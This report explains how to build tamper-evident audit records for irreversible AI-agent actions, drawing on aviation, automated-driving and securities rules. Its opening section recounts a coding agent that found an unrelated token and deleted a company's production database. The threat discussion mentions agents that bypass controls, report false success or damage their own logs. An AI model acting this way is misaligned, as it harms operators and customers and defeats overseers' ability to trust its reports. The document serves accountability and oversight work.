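# Tamper-resistant audit records for the most consequential automated actions

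## What an audit record has to prove

An audit record is an entry that an organisation keeps as evidence of one action. It records what happened, what carried it out, on whose authority, when, and with what result. Accountants, hospitals and securities firms kept such records long before AI agents existed, mostly for actions that people took themselves or through a computer. Software now carries out many of the same actions with no person at the keyboard. A few, such as deleting a production database, sending a large payment or switching off a safety setting, can do harm before anyone can step in. Afterwards, the organisation may have to convince a customer, an insurer or a court that its account of events is right.

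### A deletion and the questions after it

On 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential failed. It searched for another and found an API token, a string that gives a program access to a service, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single request to delete a storage volume. The volume was gone nine seconds later, and by Crane's account so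 were its backups, because Railway kept them in the same place.

Establishing what ran is easier than establishing who allowed it. Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command as Crane does. The token was valid, and Railway's system ran the request as it would have run one from a person or a deployment script. But Crane says that nobody asked for a deletion and that Railway gave him no warning of how much the token could do. He also says Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

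It took three days to establish what had changed. Crane at first had only a three-month-old backup, and after 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Railway then recovered the newer data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Press accounts such as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* rely on Crane's post for the events, so they add little independent confirmation.

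The remaining question is whether anyone should believe the log. The most quoted document in the case is what Crane calls the agent's confession, in which the model lists the safety rules it broke and says it "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as testimony, but it is weak evidence because the model wrote it afterwards, on request, and outsiders cannot check whether it guessed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for agent audit trails, leaves out even the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, partly because such text varies between providers and versions. It records the action the model proposed and, separately, the command that ran.

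That split follows from how agents work. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent as taking a goal, breaking it into steps and carrying them out with tools. The language model inside the agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "run this shell command". The harness, the program that runs the model as an agent, passes the request to the tool, returns the result to the model and usually writes the log. At PocketOS the harness was Cursor, a coding product, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

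An action is irreversible if nobody can fully restore the previous state at an acceptable cost and in time to prevent the harm. The PocketOS deletion meets this definition because the data came back too late. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day reconstructing those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

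Whether an action is irreversible also depends on how it is carried out. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another loss that April, a Railway employee told the customer that the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour window now applied to the API too. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery and was told that Railway's safeguard covered only the deletion of whole volumes.

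### Debugging logs and evidence

Most software logs exist so that engineers can find out why something broke. The same people write and read them, so they have no reason to falsify them, and a missing line wastes a few hours of someone's time. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that current monitoring tools for agents assume the same arrangement, with editable logs that one cooperative party both produces and uses.

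Evidence has to convince a more sceptical reader. PocketOS, Railway and the maker of Cursor each had an interest in where the blame fell, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he posted. A log that Railway's engineers trust completely may do little to persuade PocketOS's lawyers, who will want to know who could have changed it and what it might leave out. One file can serve both readers, but only if its designers planned for the sceptical one, because most of the necessary protections have to be in place before the event.

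### Four properties

To convince a sceptical reader, a set of records must meet four requirements, and it can fail any one of them while meeting the other three. Several examples below use a hypothetical case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. Company policy requires a person to approve each recipient and attachment beforehand through an authorization server, which issues and logs a permission called a grant. Every outgoing email must also pass through a mail gateway, which keeps its own log.

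**Integrity** means that the stored records are the ones originally written. Suppose an administrator opens the agent's log in April and changes the recipient of one March email from a newspaper to the firm's lawyer. Every email still has an entry, the entry was true when the harness wrote it, and the file has not been lost, but the reader sees the wrong recipient. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four attacks on integrity: editing entries, deleting them, reordering them, and forking the log, which means keeping two consistent histories and showing each to a different reader. They tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and with ordinary logging their checking program detected none of the attacks.

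**Completeness** means that every action in scope has a record. Deleting an entry violates both completeness and integrity, but if the entry was never written, only completeness fails. In Zhao's example, the agent's log lists three emails and passes every cryptographic check, but the gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

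Zhao also gives a short proof that checking the agent's log alone cannot close this gap. The proof compares two histories. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In the second, it also sends *c* without approval, and the log omits *c*. The two logs are identical, so any check that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both histories, and the verdict "every email had approval" would be false for the second. Signing the log doesn't help, because *c* was never in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their design.

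**Truth of content** means that the entry was right when it was written. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber, quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, says that agents sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that all went well, though he gives no figures. A harness that stores such a report unaltered has an intact, durable record that is false. In subtler cases, a reader can misunderstand what an entry means. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user, meirelon, received a message that a volume was deleted while Railway still held it for the 48-hour window, and kept repeating the command because the volume was still on the list. The message was accurate in a sense, as the user later granted, but an investigator who found it in a log could easily conclude that the data no longer existed. In Zhao's case, the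 agent's chat interface logs a user's confirmation of one email, although the authorization server holds no grant for it. The entry is good evidence that the interface registered a confirmation under that account, but does little to show that anyone gave the approval the policy requires.

**Durability** means that the record still exists and can be read when somebody needs it. Zhao's firm loses an hour of its authorization server's log in a storage migration. No grant survives anywhere for one email sent in that hour, so the right verdict is "undecidable" instead of "violation", because the grant may have existed. In the PocketOS case, an audit log on the deleted volume would have disappeared along with the database and the backups.

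### Who or what can spoil a record

| Source of trouble | Typical ways it happens | Properties at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A migration loses entries, a full disk stops the logger, a clock runs fast | Completeness, truth, durability |
| Outside intruder | Someone takes over the machine that writes the log, alters or erases old entries and adds false ones | All four |
| Administrator | An employee uses ordinary access rights to change or purge entries, or pauses logging for an hour | Integrity, completeness, durability |
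| The operator as an institution | Management has the history rewritten before handing it over, leaves an awkward class of action unlogged, or sets a short deletion date | All four |
| The automated system | The agent acts by an unlogged route, reports success for a step that failed, or deletes the files that hold the log | Completeness, truth and durability; integrity too if it can write to the log |

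Good design can protect log entries written before a break-in, or at least expose changes to them. Following Schneier and Kelsey (1999), Bindschaedler and colleagues make no claim about entries written after an attacker has full control of the machine. Those entries may be false from the start, and they will still pass every later check.

Conventional security is designed to protect the operator from everyone else, so the operator is the hardest threat for it to handle. A company that controls its administrators, storage and signing keys can fabricate a clean, consistent history. Only evidence outside the company's control, such as a second party's own record of the same actions, can contradict that history.

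The newest entry in the table is the automated system, which needs no motive to damage its log. The PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for a credential and used what it found, without trying to hide anything. An agent with that much access can also damage its own log as a side effect of completing a task. For the proofs, Zhao assumes that the audited side may omit actions but never records one that did not happen. If Cragg is right about agents that wrongly report success, that assumption is probably too optimistic for logs that rely on the agent's own account of results.

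### Why "tamper-proof" is the wrong word

According to Zhao, no evidence can establish that a log is tamper-proof, though vendors like to make that claim. The draft Internet standard on agent identity that the paper cites calls only for tamper-evident records. A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can alter, by any means, for as long as it exists. No operator can show this for a log on a physical machine with administrators, backups, spare keys and future software bugs. Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete or false.

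A tamper-evident record lets a reader detect later changes. A tamper-resistant record is hard to change or destroy, whether or not anyone would notice. A wax seal on a letter gives the first kind of protection and a safe gives the second. Storage that refuses to delete data before a set date is tamper-resistant, but an insider who finds a way around it may leave no trace. A signed log on an ordinary disk is tamper-evident, but any administrator can easily erase it, and the reader may then learn that something is missing without learning what it contained. Builders will normally want both kinds of protection for records of irreversible actions.

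Tamper evidence is also no use until someone checks it. That person needs to compare the log against something the suspect could not have altered too.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string, called a hash, that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, which Bindschaedler and colleagues use, produces 32 bytes. The same input always produces the same hash, changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who noted a record's hash in March can therefore recompute it in October to check whether the record has changed, without having kept a copy of the original. In Zhao's case, the gateway hashes every attachment it delivers, and the auditor compares the result with the hash in the agent's log. Because the hash depends on the exact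 bytes, saving the same fields in a different order changes it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues fix one standard encoding first. A hash cannot be used to rebuild a lost record. And because anyone can compute a hash, it gives no protection when the person who alters the record can also replace the stored hash.

A digital signature deals with that last weakness by tying the data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. Signing software typically hashes the record and combines the hash with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key was used to sign exactly this record; if one byte differs, the check fails. An intruder without the private key can alter the record but cannot produce a valid signature for the new version. However, the check doesn't show who used the key, and anyone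 who obtains it can sign with it, much as anyone who obtained Crane's token could delete his database. The check also doesn't show whether an entry is true. An operator who owns the key can still rewrite the log and sign it again. To make such changes detectable, designers include each entry's hash in the next entry, which forms a hash chain, and give the latest hash to an outside witness.

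## How aviation, automated driving and securities trading keep their records

Regulators have written detailed record-keeping rules for aircraft, automated cars and securities firms, and none of those rules depends on hash chains or outside witnesses. Each set of rules grew out of a different worry about evidence. In aviation, records may be destroyed when an aircraft burns or sinks. In automated driving, the driver and the carmaker may each say the other was in control when a collision happened. In securities trading, a broker's staff may want to alter the record of a bad trade. Anyone who borrows one of these protections for AI agents needs to know which of these problems it was designed to address.

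### Aircraft

An airliner carries two recorders, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates in the United States. The flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores conversation and other sounds on the flight deck. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that engine noise, stall warnings and the clicks of switches help investigators work out engine speed, system failures and the time of an event.

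The rule refers to the FAA's equipment standard for voice recorders, which adopts the crash tests in ED-112A, a standard from the European aviation electronics body EUROCAE. The memory unit has to survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity lasting 6.5 milliseconds. It must also keep its data through an hour of fire at 1,100 °C, ten hours at 260 °C, the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres and 30 days in seawater. None of these tests covers an airline deliberately getting rid of a recording. A crew can stop the voice recorder by pulling its circuit breaker, and investigators want them to do so after a minor incident.

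A cockpit voice recorder starts when the aircraft has power and runs until somebody cuts the power or switches it off, recording over its oldest audio as it goes. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and the American minimum later rose to two hours. In a severe crash, the loss of power usually stops the recorder, which preserves the last two hours. If the aircraft lands safely and stays powered at the gate, the recorder keeps running and gradually erases the audio of the flight.

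Investigators lost the audio of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 in this way. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of the Boeing 737-9 as it climbed after leaving Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, told reporters that nobody had pulled the recorder's circuit breaker. According to Carrier Management (2024), she said that a maintenance team went to get the recorder at about the two-hour mark. By then it had recorded over the audio of the emergency.

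Associated Press (2024) quotes Homendy as saying that without the audio, investigators could not fully understand the challenges the crew had faced. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that when the pilots took off their oxygen masks, noise in their headsets stopped them from hearing each other or air traffic control, so they put the masks back on. Investigators established this without the audio, but they had no recording of how the two pilots coordinated in the meantime.

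Alaska 1282 was one of many such cases. The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten relevant sound, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. It first asked for 25-hour recorders after an Air Canada crew lined up with an occupied taxiway at San Francisco in July 2017 and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had overwritten the approach before Air Canada's managers learned how serious the event was.

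Since 16 May 2025, the United States has required a 25-hour voice recorder on new aircraft in airline service, and on other new transport aircraft that are designed for airlines and have 30 or more passenger seats. For new aircraft with fewer seats that must carry a recorder, the requirement starts in February 2027 if they weigh about 27,000 kilograms or more, and in February 2029 if they are lighter. The EU has required 25 hours on new aircraft above that weight since 2021. Congress also ordered operators to refit existing airliners by May 2030. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour unit costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, so memory had long since stopped being the obstacle to longer recordings. Refitting costs more because the operator has to buy a new recorder for about $25,000.

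More recording time would have saved the Alaska recording if someone had secured the device by the following day. The NTSB therefore asks for both recorders with longer memory and effective airline procedures for preserving recordings.

The other recent loss of recorder data involved a Boeing 737-800 flown by Jeju Air, which crashed at Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024, killing 179 people. ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash* reports that both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, citing South Korean officials' account of the NTSB's analysis. The devices could supply earlier data, but the minutes investigators most needed had never been recorded, so overwriting played no part.

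AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*, published about two weeks after the accident, gives the leading theory that the aircraft lost all electrical power. Its ADS-B transmitter, which broadcasts the aircraft's position to receivers on the ground, stopped at the same time as the recorders. This was an early theory, not an official finding. If it is right, a single failure stopped both recorders and cut off the position record that outsiders were keeping. The armour around the recorders' memory could not help, because no new data was reaching it. The FAA notes that the latest voice recorders include a battery so they can keep recording to the end of a flight after the aircraft's electrical system fails.

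American law also restricts the use of voice recordings. After a reportable accident, the airline must keep the recording for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. The NTSB often collects the device, and the FAA may obtain the data through the NTSB. The FAA may not use the recording to fine a pilot or take action against a licence. Pilots' unions still objected to 25 hours of memory, mainly because they feared misuse of the recordings and disciplinary action against crews. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters also expected crews to speak less freely if employers might misread their conversations. A few individual commenters added that the longer recording would capture earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that its own use would not change, but conceded that it does not control what an airline does with a recording once the device is returned to its owner.

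### Automated driving

A car's record mainly needs to show whether the driver or the automated system was in control. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. Cars approved under the regulation must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

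In its original form, the regulation requires the DSSAD to log eleven types of occurrence. It must record when the system is switched on or off, demands for the driver to take over, and any reduction or suppression of the driver's input. It must also record the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre and the start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because the driver has not responded. The other occurrences are a detected collision, a trigger signal to the car's separate crash recorder, and severe failures of the lane keeping system or of the vehicle. Each entry holds a flag for the type of occurrence, the reason where one applies, the date, and the time to within one second.

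Suppose a car hits a barrier at 14:03:31, and the driver says the system was steering. The DSSAD may show that the system demanded a takeover at 14:03:12 and deactivated at 14:03:27, with the driver turning the wheel recorded as the reason. A court could use these entries to trace who had control and when. However, the carmaker's own software writes the reason code, and the carmaker may be the other party to the dispute. The DSSAD has no second record of whether the driver turned the wheel.

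The regulation requires the data to remain available after an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, and to be retrievable even when the car's main power has failed. It also requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as erasure, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. The original text does not fix the number of entries the memory must hold. The manufacturer documents the capacity, and the newest entries replace the oldest when the memory is full.

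National law largely determines how long the data must be kept and who may see it. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the car to store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system has a technical fault. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Traffic authorities can demand it, as can people who need it to pursue or defend against a claim arising from an accident. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, manufacturers that want a lane keeping system listed as self-driving in Britain must explain how to download the DSSAD data and state how long the car retains it in Britain. The evidence available to a car's owner or an insurer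 may therefore differ between the two countries, even for the same model.

The UN list also leaves out most of what would explain a crash. It has no fields for location, speed, camera images or the objects that the software detected. The separate crash recorder covers speed and braking, but only for a few seconds around an impact. An investigator may be able to prove that the system was driving when the car hit a pedestrian and still not know whether the software had detected anyone.

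UNECE's members have been drafting broader regulations for automated driving systems. At a meeting ahead of the June 2026 sessions, Japan's representative reported that the DSSAD provisions had moved into annexes of those drafts, with two items unresolved. Sweden's representative asked whether anyone planned to bring Regulation 157 into line with them, according to UNECE's minutes. Otherwise, cars approved under Regulation 157 could keep different records from those approved under the new regulations.

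### Securities trading

American securities rules treat a firm's own staff as a threat to its records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, preserve their records. They must keep an itemised daily record of every purchase and sale for six years, and order tickets and business correspondence for three. All of these records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

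Before the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms that kept electronic records had to use write-once storage exclusively, according to the SEC's guide to the changes. Such storage prevents a record from being changed or erased before its retention term ends. The requirement dated from 1997, and in the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* the agency's chair compared it to burning a CD. It was difficult for the many firms that ran their business on constantly changing databases. The amendments took effect on 3 January 2023, with a compliance date of 3 May, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*.

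Firms may still use write-once storage, or they may use a system that "permits original records to be re-created if altered, over-written, or erased". Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) quotes this proposed wording, which the SEC adopted in substance. The system must log every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it.

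If an employee tries to change the price of a recorded trade from $41.20 to $41.02, write-once storage blocks the change, and a legitimate correction has to be added as a new record beside the old one. A system with an audit trail allows the change but keeps the old price, the time and the employee's identifier. An examiner can recover $41.20 either way. But the audit trail protects the record only if the people who can edit trades cannot also edit the trail, because an administrator who can edit both could remove the old price and the evidence of the change. The rule requires the trail to keep records authentic and reliable, but it doesn't require the firm to give a fingerprint of the trail to anyone outside.

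The audit trail requirement is also limited to final records that other rules oblige the firm to keep, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) points out. A firm needs a trail for the finished daily list of trades, but not for each version of that list as it fills up during the day. This spares firms from keeping a large volume of data, but an examiner may find no record of what a trader saw at 11 a.m.

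Regulators are the main outside readers. Someone must undertake to give them the records if the firm will not. This used to be an outside company with its own access, but since the SEC's amendments took effect in January 2023, a designated senior executive of the firm may do it instead, according to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*. The amendments also adapted the undertaking that cloud providers and other outside record-keepers give. Relying on an executive is convenient but a weaker safeguard when management has something to hide.

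EU law requires more detail about algorithmic orders. Under the 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, known as MiFID II, a firm that uses high-frequency trading algorithms must keep an accurate, time-ordered record of every order it places, including those it cancels. Under the detailed rules, the firm must keep these records for five years and identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. Cancelled orders are important evidence because some traders manipulate prices with orders they never intend to execute, which a record of completed trades alone would omit.

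Such records are useful only if different firms' clocks agree. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* replaced the 2017 clock rules on 2 March 2026. It measures every clock against Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time, and sets stricter limits for faster trading. A microsecond is a millionth of a second. The European Commission gives these limits in an annex:

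| Who keeps the clock | Largest permitted error | Unit of the timestamp, or finer |
|---|---|---|
| Trading venue that processes and acknowledges an order within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Slower electronic trading venue | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |
| Firm using high-frequency algorithms | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Firm trading by voice, by negotiation, or through quote requests that a person answers | 1 second | 1 second |

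A timestamp's precision is different from its clock's accuracy. A high-frequency trading firm records times in steps a thousand times finer than its clock's permitted error. Those steps can put events in order within the firm's own log if one clock stamps them all. But two firms' clocks may each be off by 100 microseconds in opposite directions, so if their entries are less than 200 microseconds apart, the timestamps alone cannot show which event came first.

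The Commission also requires trading firms and venues to document where in their systems timestamps are applied, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement every year. Even with a perfect clock, timestamps can be misleading if one program stamps an order on arrival and another stamps it after processing. The Commission saw little value in more precise timestamps for trades agreed by voice, because there is already a delay between agreeing a trade and entering it.

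The same regulation requires completeness checks, but only from companies that run consolidated tapes, the feeds that combine market data from across the EU. A tape operator must confirm that it has received the data it was sent, give each incoming message an identification code and periodically compare what came in with what it published. Rule 17a-4's storage options protect the records that a firm puts into the system but include no such comparison.

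### What carries over to software agents

Flight recorders are built to resist physical destruction, while trading records are stored in ways meant to keep the firm's own staff from altering them. An institution that faces both threats needs both protections, because a fireproof box would not stop a manager with edit access from changing a trade database, and a voice recording on ordinary write-once storage would burn with the aircraft.

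Neither defence helps if nobody creates the record, as the Alaska investigation also showed. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the door plug during production so that others could repair rivets, and that somebody then closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it down. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection of the refitted part, but no one made one. None of the workers whom investigators interviewed admitted to knowing who had opened the plug. The NTSB had to use other evidence, including a photograph of the closed plug with the hardware missing, to work out when the plug was open, and for some periods it could not tell.

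The removal record depended on the people doing the work, who had little training in the procedure and rarely performed the task. A flight recorder runs whether or not the pilots think of it. Similarly, when an agent takes an irreversible action, the component that carries it out should record it automatically, without relying on the model to report it.

An agent's log, like a flight recorder, should also be independent of the system it records. It needs storage and credentials that survive anything the agent can do to its own environment. If the power-loss theory is right, Jeju Air's recorders shared a weakness with the aircraft they were recording, as PocketOS's backups apparently did with its database. An aircraft over an ocean has to carry its records with it, but a software operator can send copies to several distant data centres, so physical armour matters much less for an agent's log.

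Overwriting old records is a poor model for agents. Aviation accepted a short recording loop when memory was scarce, and investigators lost evidence when people noticed an incident late. A record of a deletion or a payment takes up very little space, and the customer may not complain for months. As in the Alaska case, though, even software firms with long retention periods need someone who knows how to stop routine deletion after an incident and has the authority to do it.

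Builders of agents can follow the example of cars and trading firms by recording who had control. A car's DSSAD logs each handover and the reason for it, and an EU trading record identifies the person or algorithm behind a decision. The PocketOS deletion showed that a valid token does not reveal who or what is using it. An agent's record should therefore list the account separately from the person or program using it, and show when a person took over. Most agents probably do not need microsecond clocks, because their steps usually take far longer than a microsecond. It is still useful to state the clock's margin of error and to take the timestamp at the same point in every step, because an investigator may have to match the harness's log with a cloud provider's.

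The exemption for drafts in Rule 17a-4 is a poor fit for agents, because a refused request or a command that changed between proposal and execution may be the best evidence of what went wrong. After an air accident, a public investigator with no stake in the outcome usually takes custody of the recorder, but when an agent deletes a customer's data, the companies involved often hold all the logs themselves. Those logs therefore need stronger protection against the companies' own staff than a flight recorder needs.

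The fixed list is the hardest feature to copy for agents. Regulators could settle on eleven occurrences to record for lane keeping because the system does one job. An agent with access to a command line can delete a volume, email a contract or change a firewall through the same tool, and it may later get tools that didn't exist when the list was written. A rule for agents has to define the actions that need the strongest records by their possible consequences, because nobody can list them all in advance.

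## Grading actions and setting the record each grade needs

An agent may take thousands of steps a day, but only a few of them could do lasting harm. Grading actions lets an organisation keep the strongest records for those few. An action's consequence grade reflects how bad its effects could be and how hard they would be to undo. Each consequence grade has a record grade, which is a set of record-keeping requirements. The organisation has to set both grades before the agent starts work, because an approval or an outside copy made after the action proves much less.

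### Four questions about each kind of action

The grader, a person or program outside the agent, first checks whether the action could hurt anyone or cost more than the organisation would write off without an inquiry. If it could do neither, it gets grade 1, as reading a file or searching a product list usually does. For every other action, the grader answers four questions on a scale from 1 to 4, and the highest answer becomes the grade. The limits below would suit a mid-sized company, but a bank or hospital would choose its own.

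| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Yes, with one command, within minutes | Yes, from a tested backup, before any harm | Only in part, at high cost or with an outsider's help | Not in time to prevent the harm |
| How severe is the worst likely harm? | Loss under $50 | Loss up to $1,000 | Loss up to $10,000 | Larger loss, injury or loss of a legal right |
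| How many people could it affect? | Nobody outside the team | Up to 10 | Up to 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| How soon would someone notice? | Within an hour | Within a day | Before the chance to undo it runs out | After that, or never |

A backup that takes three days to load is good enough for an archive but useless for a booking system that customers need the next morning. Some effects cannot be undone at all. For example, if an agent emails a trade secret to a stranger, nobody can make that person forget it.

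An undo feature is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose someone notices the mistake *n* hours after the action, the undo feature stays available for *w* hours, restoring the data takes *r* hours, and harm begins *h* hours after the action. The organisation can prevent the harm only if *n* is less than *w* and *n* + *r* is less than *h*. In the PocketOS deletion, *w* was zero, recovery took about three days, and harm began the next morning. The 48-hour window that Railway has since added to its API would probably have met both conditions. But if an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and the owner first looks at 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the window has closed.

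The count of people affected includes those outside the account that the agent is working in. The PocketOS request named one storage volume, but most of the people it harmed had probably never heard of Railway.

### Why the worst answer sets the grade

An average would let good answers cancel out a bad one. Suppose a hospital's agent deletes a penicillin allergy from one patient's file. Staff can retype the entry in seconds, the mistake affects one person, and a nurse would probably notice within a day, but the patient could be given penicillin and die. On the scale above, the answers are 1 for reversibility, 4 for severity, 2 for people and 2 for delay. Their average of 2.25 would put the deletion among the routine edits, even though retyping the entry would not remove the danger to a patient who had already been given the drug.

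Another objection to averaging is that the numbers 1 to 4 rank the answers but do not measure how far apart they are. If the hospital had labelled its top level 10 instead of 4, the average would have risen from 2.25 to 3.75 for the same action. The highest answer would still have been the top level.

Grading an action by its worst answer places some actions higher than they deserve. A wrong opening time in a newsletter with 1,200 subscribers scores 4 because of the number of people it reaches, though the worst outcome is a few wasted trips. Over-grading is still the safer mistake, because it delays an action by a few seconds and uses extra storage, while under-grading may lose evidence that the organisation can't recover. If too many harmless actions reach the top grade, the organisation can change the limit that put them there and record why.

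### Grades in American federal rules

American federal agencies have graded whole computer systems by their highest impact rating for two decades. Under FIPS 199, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency separately rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) uses a definition under which a single "high" makes the whole system high-impact. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets security policy for most civilian agencies.

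NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53B, lists the security measures that go with each rating. All three lists include the basics of logging. The agency must choose which events to log, record what happened and who was involved, protect the logs from unauthorised changes and keep them for a set term. Several measures appear only in the high list:

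- The agency stores its logs on a physically separate system or component.
- Cryptography protects the integrity of the logs and of the tools that read them.
- The system keeps evidence that ties a person or program to an action, so that they cannot credibly deny it later.
- Staff get a warning when log storage is filling up and an immediate alert when logging fails.
- Entries from different components go into one system-wide trail in time order.
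- Authorised staff can change what the system logs when a threat changes.
- Analysts combine the logs with other data, such as vulnerability scans and records of who entered the building.

Separate storage takes money and staff time, so it makes sense to reserve it for high-impact systems. Limiting cryptographic protection to those systems is harder to defend now that hashing takes so little computation.

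OMB memorandum M-21-31, issued in 2021, ranked types of log by criticality, from 0 for the most important to 3, and placed agencies on four event-logging tiers, from EL0 to EL3. An agency reached EL1 by meeting the requirements for the most critical logs and EL3 by meeting them for every type. Vought rescinded the memorandum on 22 May 2026.

Agencies struggled with the old rule in large part because of the volume of logs. The rule required them to keep logs for 30 months, according to *M-26-14*, a guide from Splunk, which sells logging software. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for EL3. Vought writes that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

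The replacement, M-26-14, requires agencies to set priorities by risk, with an emphasis on high-impact and other high-value systems. Every agency must still log which identity performed an operation, which data someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and any change in privileges. Logs must stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. This is not entirely consistent with the memorandum's own scale of logging quality, which requires six months of searchable logs only at level 4, the top level, and three months at level 3. Each computer system gets its own level, set by its lowest score on any part of the scale, as under the worst-answer rule.

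Agencies have 320 days to reach level 3 after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency releases a technical guide. The guide came out in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, so the deadline falls in June or July 2027. Level 3 includes regular hashing of logs, which NIST lists only for high-impact systems, so this protection will become common. The memorandum sets no deadline for level 4, which adds a two-stage approval before anyone retires old logs.

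The federal scale's coverage thresholds are poorly suited to irreversible actions. Level 3 requires logs from at least 90 percent of a system's hardware and software, and level 4 requires at least 95 percent. That may be enough to trace an intruder, who often leaves evidence on several machines. But if an agent takes 40 irreversible actions a day and the log captures 95 percent of them, two actions a day go unrecorded.

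### Grades in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and it classes them mostly by what they are used for. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as scoring credit applications and filtering CVs. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A coding agent that manages a company's databases would often fall outside both annexes, however much damage it could do.

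The central duty on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. These records must help people identify risky situations or substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Article 12 fixes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Those logs must give the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

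Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Article 19 applies to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and Article 26 applies to the deployer, which uses it. Each must keep the logs it controls. Six months is short for a harm that people notice late. Someone refused a loan in January may not question the decision until September, when the logs could already be deleted.

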